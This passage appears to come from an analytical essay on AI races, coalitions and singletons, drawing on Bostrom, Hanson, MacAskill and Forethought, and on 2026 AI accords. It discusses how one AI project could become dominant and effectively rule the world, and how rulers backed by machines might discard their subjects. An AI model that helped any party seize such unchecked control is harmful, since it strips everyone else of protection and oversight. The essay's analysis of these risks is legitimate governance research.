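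Past conquerors also died. Stalin's terror and the Mongols' massacres ended, or at least eased, under later rulers, while in China this happened only under another dynasty. Only Ashoka and Augustus became milder in their own lifetimes. A singleton whose ruler never died would be much less likely to soften through a change of ruler. However, Olson observes that subjects had good reason to shout "long live the king", because a ruler who expects to last has less reason to plunder, and disputed successions can be bloody. With an immortal ruler, people would avoid disputed successions but remain under the original conqueror.

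The historical record probably makes conquerors look more capable of change than they were. Augustus wrote his own account of his achievements, and Rashid al-Din worked for the king whose reforms he praised. The Han had an interest in making Qin look worse, and chroniclers of the Mongol invasions gave death tolls for single cities that seem impossibly high. Exaggerating either the cruelty of a conquest or the mildness of the rule that followed makes the conqueror seem to have changed more. These biases should lower estimates of how often victory softens a conqueror.

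The most important difference is that past rulers needed their subjects. Ghazan wanted the peasants' grain, and Museveni's rebels needed villagers to feed them. Because AI could remove that need, a singleton is far less likely to soften out of self-interest. Suppose machines already supply the ruler in the earlier example with 10,000 sacks of grain a year. If he ruined the village, he would lose 25 sacks, a quarter of one percent of his income. If machines could produce 30 sacks on the same land, a ruler who cared only about revenue would gain by removing the villagers, even if his rule was secure and he planned far ahead.

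## Can a broad coalition win, and what traits would that favour?

A ruler whose machines do all the work does not need subjects, but may first need partners to get there. No AI company controls its own chip factories, power stations and army, and no country makes every part of the machinery that produces advanced chips. If a contestant can win only with other people's help, the race may favour traits that attract helpers, and ruthlessness often drives them away.

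### What partners look for

Suppose a founder offers a chip-making country a share of the benefits of victory. The offer is worth that share multiplied by the chance that the alliance wins and by the chance that the founder then keeps the promise. If the country is 90 percent confident that the founder will keep it, a tenth of the benefits may be enough. If it is only 30 percent confident, the founder would have to offer three tenths, and with three such partners would have to promise 90 percent of the benefits.

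Fair division helps an alliance stay together. Suppose any two of three equal parties can win. If A and B agree to split the prize equally, C can offer B 60 percent and keep 40. A can then offer C half, and the bidding can go on forever, because whoever is left out can always make a better offer. It stops only if the parties have a reason to settle on one division, such as a shared belief that equal shares are fair, or if they can make an agreement that nobody can break. Legitimacy also helps, because engineers, soldiers and taxpayers who accept an alliance's right to act need less pay and less supervision. The alliance would have less need for legitimacy as AI replaced human workers.

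These rewards favour a reputation for honesty more reliably than honesty itself. A founder has to keep the most important promise after victory, when nobody can punish them for breaking it, and a patient liar would keep every smaller promise until then. The rewards also encourage fairness only towards parties with something to offer. An alliance could divide the world fairly among its members and leave nothing for countries without chips, money or weapons.

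### Why a winning coalition may shrink

Members may also want fewer partners once they have enough to win. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker proposed the size principle, which applies where one side's gain is the other's loss, members can pay each other, and everyone is rational and well informed. Under those conditions, he argued, the only coalitions that form are minimum winning coalitions, which would stop winning if any member left. If five of nine equal states can win and they split the prize equally, each gets 20 percent. Admitting the other four would cut each share to 11 percent.

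Uncertainty makes coalitions somewhat larger. Suppose each member has a 10 percent chance of contributing nothing but still collects its share. A coalition of five then wins 59 percent of the time, so each member can expect about 12 percent of the prize. A coalition of six wins 89 percent of the time, which raises each member's expected share to about 15 percent. With seven members, the expected share falls to about 14 percent. Real coalitions fit the principle only loosely. Parties in post-war Western Europe, for example, often formed governments larger or smaller than it predicts.

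The principle also fails where members don't have to divide the benefit. Each state gains as much from a cure for cancer when nine states share it as when five do. Followers of the self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom describes gain when more people join, so they have no reason to keep anyone out. Supremacy does have to be divided, because one party's control comes at the expense of another's.

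After winning, a coalition can also expel some of its members. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, ask which groups are safe from this when promises aren't binding and members who together hold most of the power can remove the rest. Two people of slightly unequal strength are not safe together, because the stronger can remove the weaker. Three of nearly equal strength are safe, because any two who removed the third would become an unsafe pair. Groups of four, five or six are unsafe, because three members can be strong enough to expel the others and would then be safe. Seven are safe, because it would take at least four to expel anyone, and no group of four, five or six is safe.

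The safe sizes are therefore 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on. In Forethought's example, 100 equal shareholders kept splitting by bare majorities until two were left. Under this theory they would split only once, with 63 of them shutting out the other 37. So fear of the next purge can protect people even when they don't trust each other, if power is evenly spread. A member with more power than all the others combined can expel them all at no risk.

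Bostrom suggested in 2004 that technology might solve this problem. He imagined a general war over resources between the eudaemonic agents he wanted to protect and their more efficient competitors. Unlike a plant competing with a more efficient one, the eudaemonic agents could survive by forming alliances with some of their competitors. Agents might also be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance and prove it, by letting others scan their minds or by altering their own motives. When the war began, rival coalitions would bid for uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic ones would get good terms from the winning coalition. Those agents would be permanently safe because the coalition's members could not change sides afterwards.

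Gentle contestants could survive a ruthless race this way, though cruel members would be preserved equally well. The commitment has to bind the strongest members as tightly as the weakest. The gentle also have to bargain while they still have something to offer, and to secure their way of life as well as their lives. Bostrom notes that some might survive only by suppressing the inclinations that made them worth saving.

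### The Allies and the Security Council

The Allies of the Second World War show that a broad coalition can win and that belonging to one can be valuable. On 1 January 1942, 26 governments signed the Declaration by United Nations. Each promised to use its full resources against the Axis powers it was at war with, and not to make a separate peace. The Allies had far more people, oil and factories than the Axis, and they won the war.

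The alliance selected for usefulness more than decency. Stalin had joined Hitler in dividing Poland in 1939, but by 1942 the Red Army was fighting most of the German army, and the other Allies needed its help. Poland's government in exile had also signed the declaration but had much less to offer. In March 1945 the Soviet secret police arrested sixteen leaders of the Polish underground, and a Moscow court tried them that June. In July, Britain and the United States withdrew recognition from the government in exile, even though it had kept its promises, and recognised the one Stalin had set up in Warsaw.

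The strong members gave themselves much better protection. Under the United Nations Charter of 1945, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China became permanent members of the Security Council, each with a veto over any substantive decision. Each can also block amendments to the Charter, so the other members cannot vote to remove its veto. This resembles Bostrom's permanent guarantee, but it protects powerful members rather than gentle ones.

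The veto slowed agreement among the Security Council's five permanent members. If each member has an 80 percent chance of accepting a proposal, all five accept it only about a third of the time. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Council could recommend military help only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. Riker saw the quarrels that followed total victory as support for the size principle, since a coalition that has defeated everyone has nobody left to win anything from. The permanent members never became a singleton, because they could not settle their most important disagreements or disarm each other.

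### Three ways to stop competition

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each stop competitive pressure from determining the future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Separate actors could do the same through strong multilateral coordination. If defence were strong enough, each authority could ignore its rivals.

If competition will shape the future whenever world government, coordination and strong defence are all missing, the chance that it does is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that no world government forms, a 70 percent chance that coordination then fails too, and an 80 percent chance that defence is then also too weak. The chance that all three are missing is about 34 percent. Dismissing the danger would take considerable confidence in at least one of the three.

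Coordination without a ruler sometimes works. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s divided their waters into numbered spots, far enough apart not to interfere with each other. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They needed no outside police. Countries also agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But a fisher who takes somebody else's spot is easy to see and gains only one good catch, whereas an AI project can be hidden and a developer who cheats could gain control of the world.

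Private information is one obstacle to such a bargain, as Assadi explains with an argument by the political scientist James Fearon. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and both know that A has a 70 percent chance of winning. A can expect 60 from war and B 20, so both should prefer any settlement that gives A between 60 and 80. If A instead believes its chance is 90 percent, and B believes A's chance is 50 percent, A insists on at least 80 and B offers at most 60.

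Sharing information would help, but may give away a side's advantage. The United States might be unable to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without revealing how to destroy them. An AI developer that showed a rival exactly why its system was better would help the rival catch up. Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might solve this problem, because they establish that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. Reliable lie detection, if anyone invents it, could let leaders prove their resolve.

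The other obstacle is commitment. Courts enforce contracts between companies, but no one can force a superpower to keep its word. A leader who will be able to take everything in two years can't credibly promise half of it today, even if the offer is sincere.

Both obstacles arose in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, with inspections and no veto to shield violators, and to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not accept the inspections, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

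### Who has agreed to what on AI?

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Each agreed to four layers of oversight for its most advanced models:

1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended.
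2. An internal team that checks those controls.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). No Chinese company signed either. The accord has no penalties and no timetable. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. Mark Zuckerberg, who drafted the accord, had distanced Meta from the September calls for pacing. He described the text as one the whole industry could accept, which helps explain why it requires so little.

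Gan points out that the signatories accepted no limit on speed, so each still gains as much as before by going faster. Even a pledge on speed would be fragile, because a company that secretly broke it would improve its chance of winning. Gan also notes that regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, brought in governments. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

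On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). So far this is an appeal, with no parties and nothing to enforce. The Security Council could enforce a framework only if neither the United States nor China used its veto.

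Those two governments have begun to talk. In May, Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had discussed possibly working together on guardrails for AI, according to *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article from a think tank that supports Trump. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it does not slow either country's AI development. Rugaber and colleagues quote Trump's explanation for not going further: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." A leader who expects to win sees little to gain from a bargain, and the other side cannot prove that expectation wrong.

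Some governments are forming coalitions to build AI faster. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* stresses cooperation on minerals, energy, computing power and chip-making. A coalition of suppliers like this could later let its members control who gets chips, but they did not form it to restrain themselves.

The most ambitious plans are still only proposals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting dangerous advances until developers can proceed without catastrophic risk, while people keep access to today's safe applications. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and inspectors would track chips and check how they are used. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose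 a single international project with the exclusive right to build advanced AI.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest a more modest model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was an international organisation that ran communications satellites from 1964, with votes in proportion to investment. The United States held a majority at first and later accepted a smaller share. An AI project on those terms might attract the United States, but its partners would have to trust a member that could outvote all of them and might control the AI before it was due to share power.

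A joint project would remove a cause of racing that the voluntary agreements leave in place. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. The labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. In practice, labs publish late and hold some findings back, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. A coalition that shared everything among its members and nothing with outsiders would avoid the last problem if it could prevent leaks.

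### Could a coalition outrun one determined rival?

Gan's formula for the length of a takeoff gives a rough idea of how much computing power a coalition would need. Suppose the coalition races a rival that starts with equal capability, and both put half their computing power into research. The coalition finishes about 4 months earlier with twice the rival's computing power, 7 months earlier with three times as much, and 12 months earlier with seven times as much. The lead grows slowly because, in this model, quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research at a given level of capability.

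The United States now has roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China, so a coalition that included the United States and pooled its members' computing power could probably win. A coalition of all other countries probably could not, because even with their combined 28 percent of the world's AI computing power, they would finish nearly six months behind the United States. Both calculations assume that each country's companies act as one team, which they do not.

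A coalition with a 12-month lead could use that time to proceed more cautiously. Gan calculates that labs following a common rule, with 12 extra months to get through the takeoff, would do best to put 7.7 percent of their computing power into research. Their risk of catastrophe would be 47 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed and 6 percent with no deadline. These figures are illustrative and exclude the danger from the rival's own AI, but they suggest that outrunning a rival would provide only part of the safety that an agreement with it could.

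Slow decisions could use up the same 12 months. Four disputes that each caused a three-month delay would be enough, and so would one theft of the coalition's methods. To keep its lead, a coalition would probably have to let a small group make urgent decisions, and that group would then be well placed to take power from the rest.

Caution also makes the coalition vulnerable to defection by its own members. Suppose it has cut research to 7.7 percent of its computing power, and a member with a fifth of the total secretly goes back to 50 percent. That member would be doing more research than all the others combined. Members would have to detect the change within weeks, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that pacing depends on seeing a rival's progress quickly. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and so many chips, and few companies can make the best chips.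 Inspectors could count chips far more easily than they could find a new algorithm. If better methods let a small cluster do the work of a large one, counting chips would no longer be enough.

A coalition could not safely rely on force to stop an outsider that refused to join. Assadi observes that a group with 5 percent of the world's output might still have considerable leverage over the other 95 percent if it had nuclear weapons. The coalition would have to make the outsider a credible offer that was better than continuing to race. An outsider that expected to finish a year behind might accept even a modest share of the benefits, provided it could verify that the coalition was ahead and would have to keep its promise after winning.

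## Is it better to end the competition early, late or never?

A coalition that won over every rival could end the competition immediately, later or never. It has a reason to hesitate, because the race may have selected the wrong winner. But the competition keeps selecting for as long as it lasts. In the earlier example, where each round multiplied reckless contestants' odds by 1.2, they held 41 percent of the power after ten rounds and 81 percent after twenty. Anyone who rejects a singleton at round ten because reckless contestants hold 41 percent of the power has to accept that they will hold 81 percent by round twenty, or find another way to change what the competition rewards.

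A singleton also concentrates all power, whereas continued competition leaves it divided. If contestants' chances of founding a singleton match their shares of power, a singleton founded at round ten has a 41 percent chance of giving reckless people control of everything. If the competition continues to round twenty, careful contestants still hold 19 percent of the power. That may be enough to protect some people somewhere, and a new technology or law might start to reward caution. By round forty, careful contestants hold less than 1 percent.

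Nobody knows how bad unending competition would be. Even agents who, like locusts, want only to grow and consume would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit each other, so their world would not be mindless. If every mind that can model itself is conscious, that world would be full of conscious beings, and it might contain as many ways of life as an ecosystem does. But the wars would continue, and kindness to those who have nothing to offer in return seems much less likely to survive.

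Preventing such a world is dangerous too. An authority would have to ban some kinds of agent, limit reproduction, weapons and the settlement of space, and stop newcomers before they grew strong. People who want such an authority usually imagine their favourite version, but they might get a tyranny, or a complacent monopolist that stops anyone from trying anything new.

### The case for stopping early

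Bostrom calls a long war among coalitions "a costly and risky detour", because the permanent alliance that might end the war would itself be a singleton, and people could have founded one directly.

Assadi warns that people who end the competition late will choose by values it has already changed, which is another reason to end it early. People today at least resemble the people whose values the singleton is meant to protect, and many of them can still pursue things that competition doesn't reward.

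Neither writer concludes that anyone should found a world government now. Bostrom treats present policy as a separate question, and Assadi thinks coordination among states may be more promising. Assadi also doubts that much can be done. The danger is most serious if competition shapes history more than leaders' decisions do, but then a decision to end the competition is also less likely to succeed.

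### The case for waiting

William MacAskill would rather keep options open. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he argues that people aren't yet wise enough to decide some of the largest questions, such as what rights AI systems should have and who should own the resources of space. An interview that MichaelA quotes gives the more general reason that earlier generations made terrible moral mistakes without noticing, so we are probably making some too and should value the ability to change course.

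Cooperation may also become easier over time. MacAskill points out that Britain and France became allies in the early 1900s after centuries of war, and Egypt and Israel became partners in the late 1970s. Even if founding a singleton by consent looks impossible today, it might be possible later, and that singleton would have a better claim to people's obedience than one founded by conquest. People may never be rid of a bad singleton founded too early, whereas they may still be able to found one after waiting too long.

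MacAskill does not want the race to go on at full speed in the meantime. He suggests, among other things, that the United States pledge to limit how much new power generation it builds each year, and invite China to do the same. Power stations are hard to hide, and each country could respond to cheating by building more. He expects leaders to be interested because they could lose their hold on power if the economy doubled every six months. But he admits that laws could hardly slow a takeoff driven by better software.

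*The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are not safe builders or overseers of powerful AI, so time to think is not enough. If that is right, a delay helps only when people use it to correct their own failings, which a society under competitive pressure may have little opportunity to do.

Waiting also requires somebody to restrain the competition. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson replies that a power strong enough to enforce a long period of reflection could also impose its own values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under a central regulator than under competition. The two disagree mainly about whether people can restrain dangerous competition without creating a power that could end all of it.

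### Hanson's case for never stopping

Hanson also thinks a world government might decay. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), he observes that large software systems become tangled and rigid until somebody replaces them, that older firms grow more slowly, and that industries with very few firms innovate less. Empires rise and fall, but whole industries and ecosystems keep improving because new firms and species replace old ones. Hanson asks which of these a world government would resemble, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

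He later added a reference to *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), which found that the risk of collapse in premodern states rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. This supports the idea that states age, but not that they decay without limit. A singleton that decayed at the same rate might also last much longer because, unlike these states, it would have no neighbours to conquer it. Assadi quotes a related argument by the economist Bryan Caplan that a global totalitarian government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its rulers would find it easier to avoid all change than to allow only safe changes.

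Decay would at least make lock-in less permanent. Hanson's *Beware Competent World Govt* considers a world government that works well but has bad goals. He invented futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If it works as he hopes, it could make a world government competent enough to last. A government told to preserve itself and please its residents might block every rival while the population dwindled towards extinction. If each generation were two thirds the size of the one before, eight billion people would have fewer than 140 million descendants after ten generations.

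The underlying worry is cultural drift, in which norms keep changing but selection is too weak to remove the harmful changes. According to *Dangers of Competent Governance*, weak government may be a large part of why past societies competed so much and therefore stayed adapted to their conditions. Hanson adds that strong government with the right goals could reverse the drift. Some regions would choose well and others badly, and in the long run the ones that chose well would survive. That only works if there are several regions, because under one world government a single bad choice could ruin everyone.

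Hanson's argument shows that a society has to remain viable to protect anything, but it doesn't show that whatever survives is good. Bostrom imagines a plague that kills all mammals. The germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call their victory good. A singleton needs to be adaptive enough to survive its environment, which is a much lower standard than beating every possible competitor. Without competitors, though, it may not notice when it falls below even that standard.

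### How long is it worth waiting?

A simple calculation shows how the case for stopping early trades off against the case for waiting. Say that people have a 50 percent chance of designing a singleton well if they stop the competition now, and that each round of waiting adds 10 points until the chance reaches 100 percent. Each round also erodes a fixed share of the human values still held by those in power. A good singleton is worth whatever share of those values remains, and a bad one is worth nothing. With erosion of 8 percent a round, stopping after n rounds is worth

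(chance of a good design) × 0.92ⁿ.

| Rounds before stopping | Chance of a good design | Worth with 8% erosion | With 12% | With 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 100% | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The best time to stop is after five rounds if erosion is 8 percent, after three if it is 12 percent, and immediately if it is 20 percent. The first round of waiting raises the chance of success by a fifth, from 50 to 60 percent, so it is worthwhile only if erosion is below about 17 percent. The fifth round raises the chance by only a ninth, so it is worthwhile only if erosion is below 10 percent.

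The answer also depends on how bad a failure would be. If a badly designed singleton would be as bad as a good one founded today would be good, stopping at once has an expected value of zero (0.5 − 0.5), and it is best to wait five rounds even with 20 percent erosion. Risks during the wait favor stopping earlier. With 8 percent erosion, a 5 percent chance each round of a disaster that leaves nothing of value moves the best time to stop from round five to round two. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, it is best to stop at once.

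Some human values may help their holders compete, and those would survive even if the competition never ended. Never stopping looks hopeless in the table because values there keep eroding at 8 percent a round, which would leave less than a fifth of them after twenty rounds. If competition instead never reduced values below 70 percent of the original, and the chance of a good design never rose above 60 percent, never stopping would be better than stopping at any time. This is roughly Hanson's position in numbers, though he would not accept today's values as the standard.

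Nobody can yet estimate most of these inputs. No one has measured how fast competition erodes the values of those in power, or knows whether the erosion continues or levels off. The chance of designing a singleton well is also a guess, and it might not rise with time, because the designers are among the people whose values are eroding. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill estimates that the variance in how good the future could be will shrink by about a third this century, as events rule out some futures. The futures ruled out include bad ones as well as good ones, so his figure can't serve as the rate of erosion.

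### Designs that stop only some of the competition

There may be options between full competition and a government that settles everything. Bostrom says a singleton could be a minimal structure that hardly disrupts its inhabitants' lives. It could permit experiments because it could step in later if one turned out badly. In *The Precipice*, Ord similarly prefers the bare minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

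A singleton of this kind could ban private armies and dangerous weapons and leave the rest alone. But those bans wouldn't stop Bostrom's mindless outsourcers, who win by being cheaper. Stopping them would take taxes and subsidies across the whole economy. Even a singleton with few rules would need to be able to detect and defeat any challenger, so its rulers would have the means to impose many more rules.

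Expiry dates would limit how long that power lasts. Forethought cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. It suggests that the period could also be a fixed amount of computation, since AI might fit centuries of thought into a few years. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. The promise of new terms helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. But Intelsat's members still had their own governments and armies when the interim agreements ran out. If a singleton's rulers have an 80 percent chance of respecting each expiry date, the chance that they respect five in a row is only 33 percent.

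Dividing power could make the expiry dates harder to ignore. Forethought suggests that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, that more than one branch of government oversee it, and that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. If three bodies must approve any use of force, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of turning corrupt, the chance that all three do is less than 1 percent. But if each has a 90 percent chance of recognising a real emergency, all three will approve action only 73 percent of the time. The protection is also much weaker if all three rely on copies of the same AI.

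Decisions that people can postpone may be the easiest to protect. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever claimed that energy first could outgrow everyone else without a war. MacAskill suggests rules that take effect only when they are needed, for example once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Such a rule requires people to give up little today, which makes it easier to agree on. The Outer Space Treaty does not make clear which private uses of space resources it forbids, so settling that now could set a useful precedent.

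### Would the winner of a race accept limits?

A winner would have little reason to accept any of this after victory unless it already wanted limits. Some people in AI already want them. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* argues that if a small group ever has to act for everyone, it should avoid locking in its own moral opinions or those of humanity today. But a race does nothing to ensure that the winner agrees. It may favour people who never doubt their plans, which would make such restraint less likely.

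The limits therefore have to be in place before anyone wins. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why a project's own rules may matter so much. By default, the project's governing board will decide what its AI obeys and who settles unclear cases. If the AI then makes the project dominant, the board becomes something like a world government without anyone planning it. Forethought thinks this possibility makes it more desirable for a coalition of democratic governments to run the project, under an interim agreement that they must renegotiate after a fixed number of years.

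Forethought's proposal would weight votes in the coalition by country and then fix them, since otherwise a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. But after a century, the fixed votes might no longer match countries' real populations. The proposal would also give countries outside the coalition large benefits and credible assurances of their independence, so that they have less reason to steal the AI or attack the project.

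Contestants may agree to such terms while they are unsure who will win. MacAskill argues that 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of the whole. This is true for anyone who values each additional slice less than the last. If satisfaction grows with the square root of the share, and the whole pie is worth 1, the certain 80 percent is worth 0.89 and the gamble 0.8. A contestant who wants as many galaxies as possible would value the two equally, and one who wants supremacy for its own sake would prefer the gamble. A guaranteed share becomes less appealing as a contestant becomes more confident of winning, so the best time to agree on limits is well before anyone is close to winning.

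An early promise to end the competition still has to hold later. Assadi describes a proposal for states to deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they broke a treaty. That might work for pollution, but no deposit would deter a state about to gain control of the world, since it could take the money back. Rivals might instead jointly build machines that enforce the treaty automatically. Each side would have to be sure the other had not tampered with the machines, and a 2015 programming contest showed how difficult that is. Entrants had to write software for checking dismantled nuclear warheads that would look legitimate to expert readers but secretly allow cheating. The winning program accepted an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon.

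Governments could also agree in advance on when to decide. A country with a clear lead might promise to pause for a month once a panel of experts judged that an intelligence explosion was beginning, and to invite any country that also paused to negotiate the rules for what came next. By then everyone would know more, and the leader would not yet be strong enough to ignore the others. The plan would work only if the panel recognised the start of the explosion in time and the leader was more than a month ahead, a lead AI companies seldom have at present.
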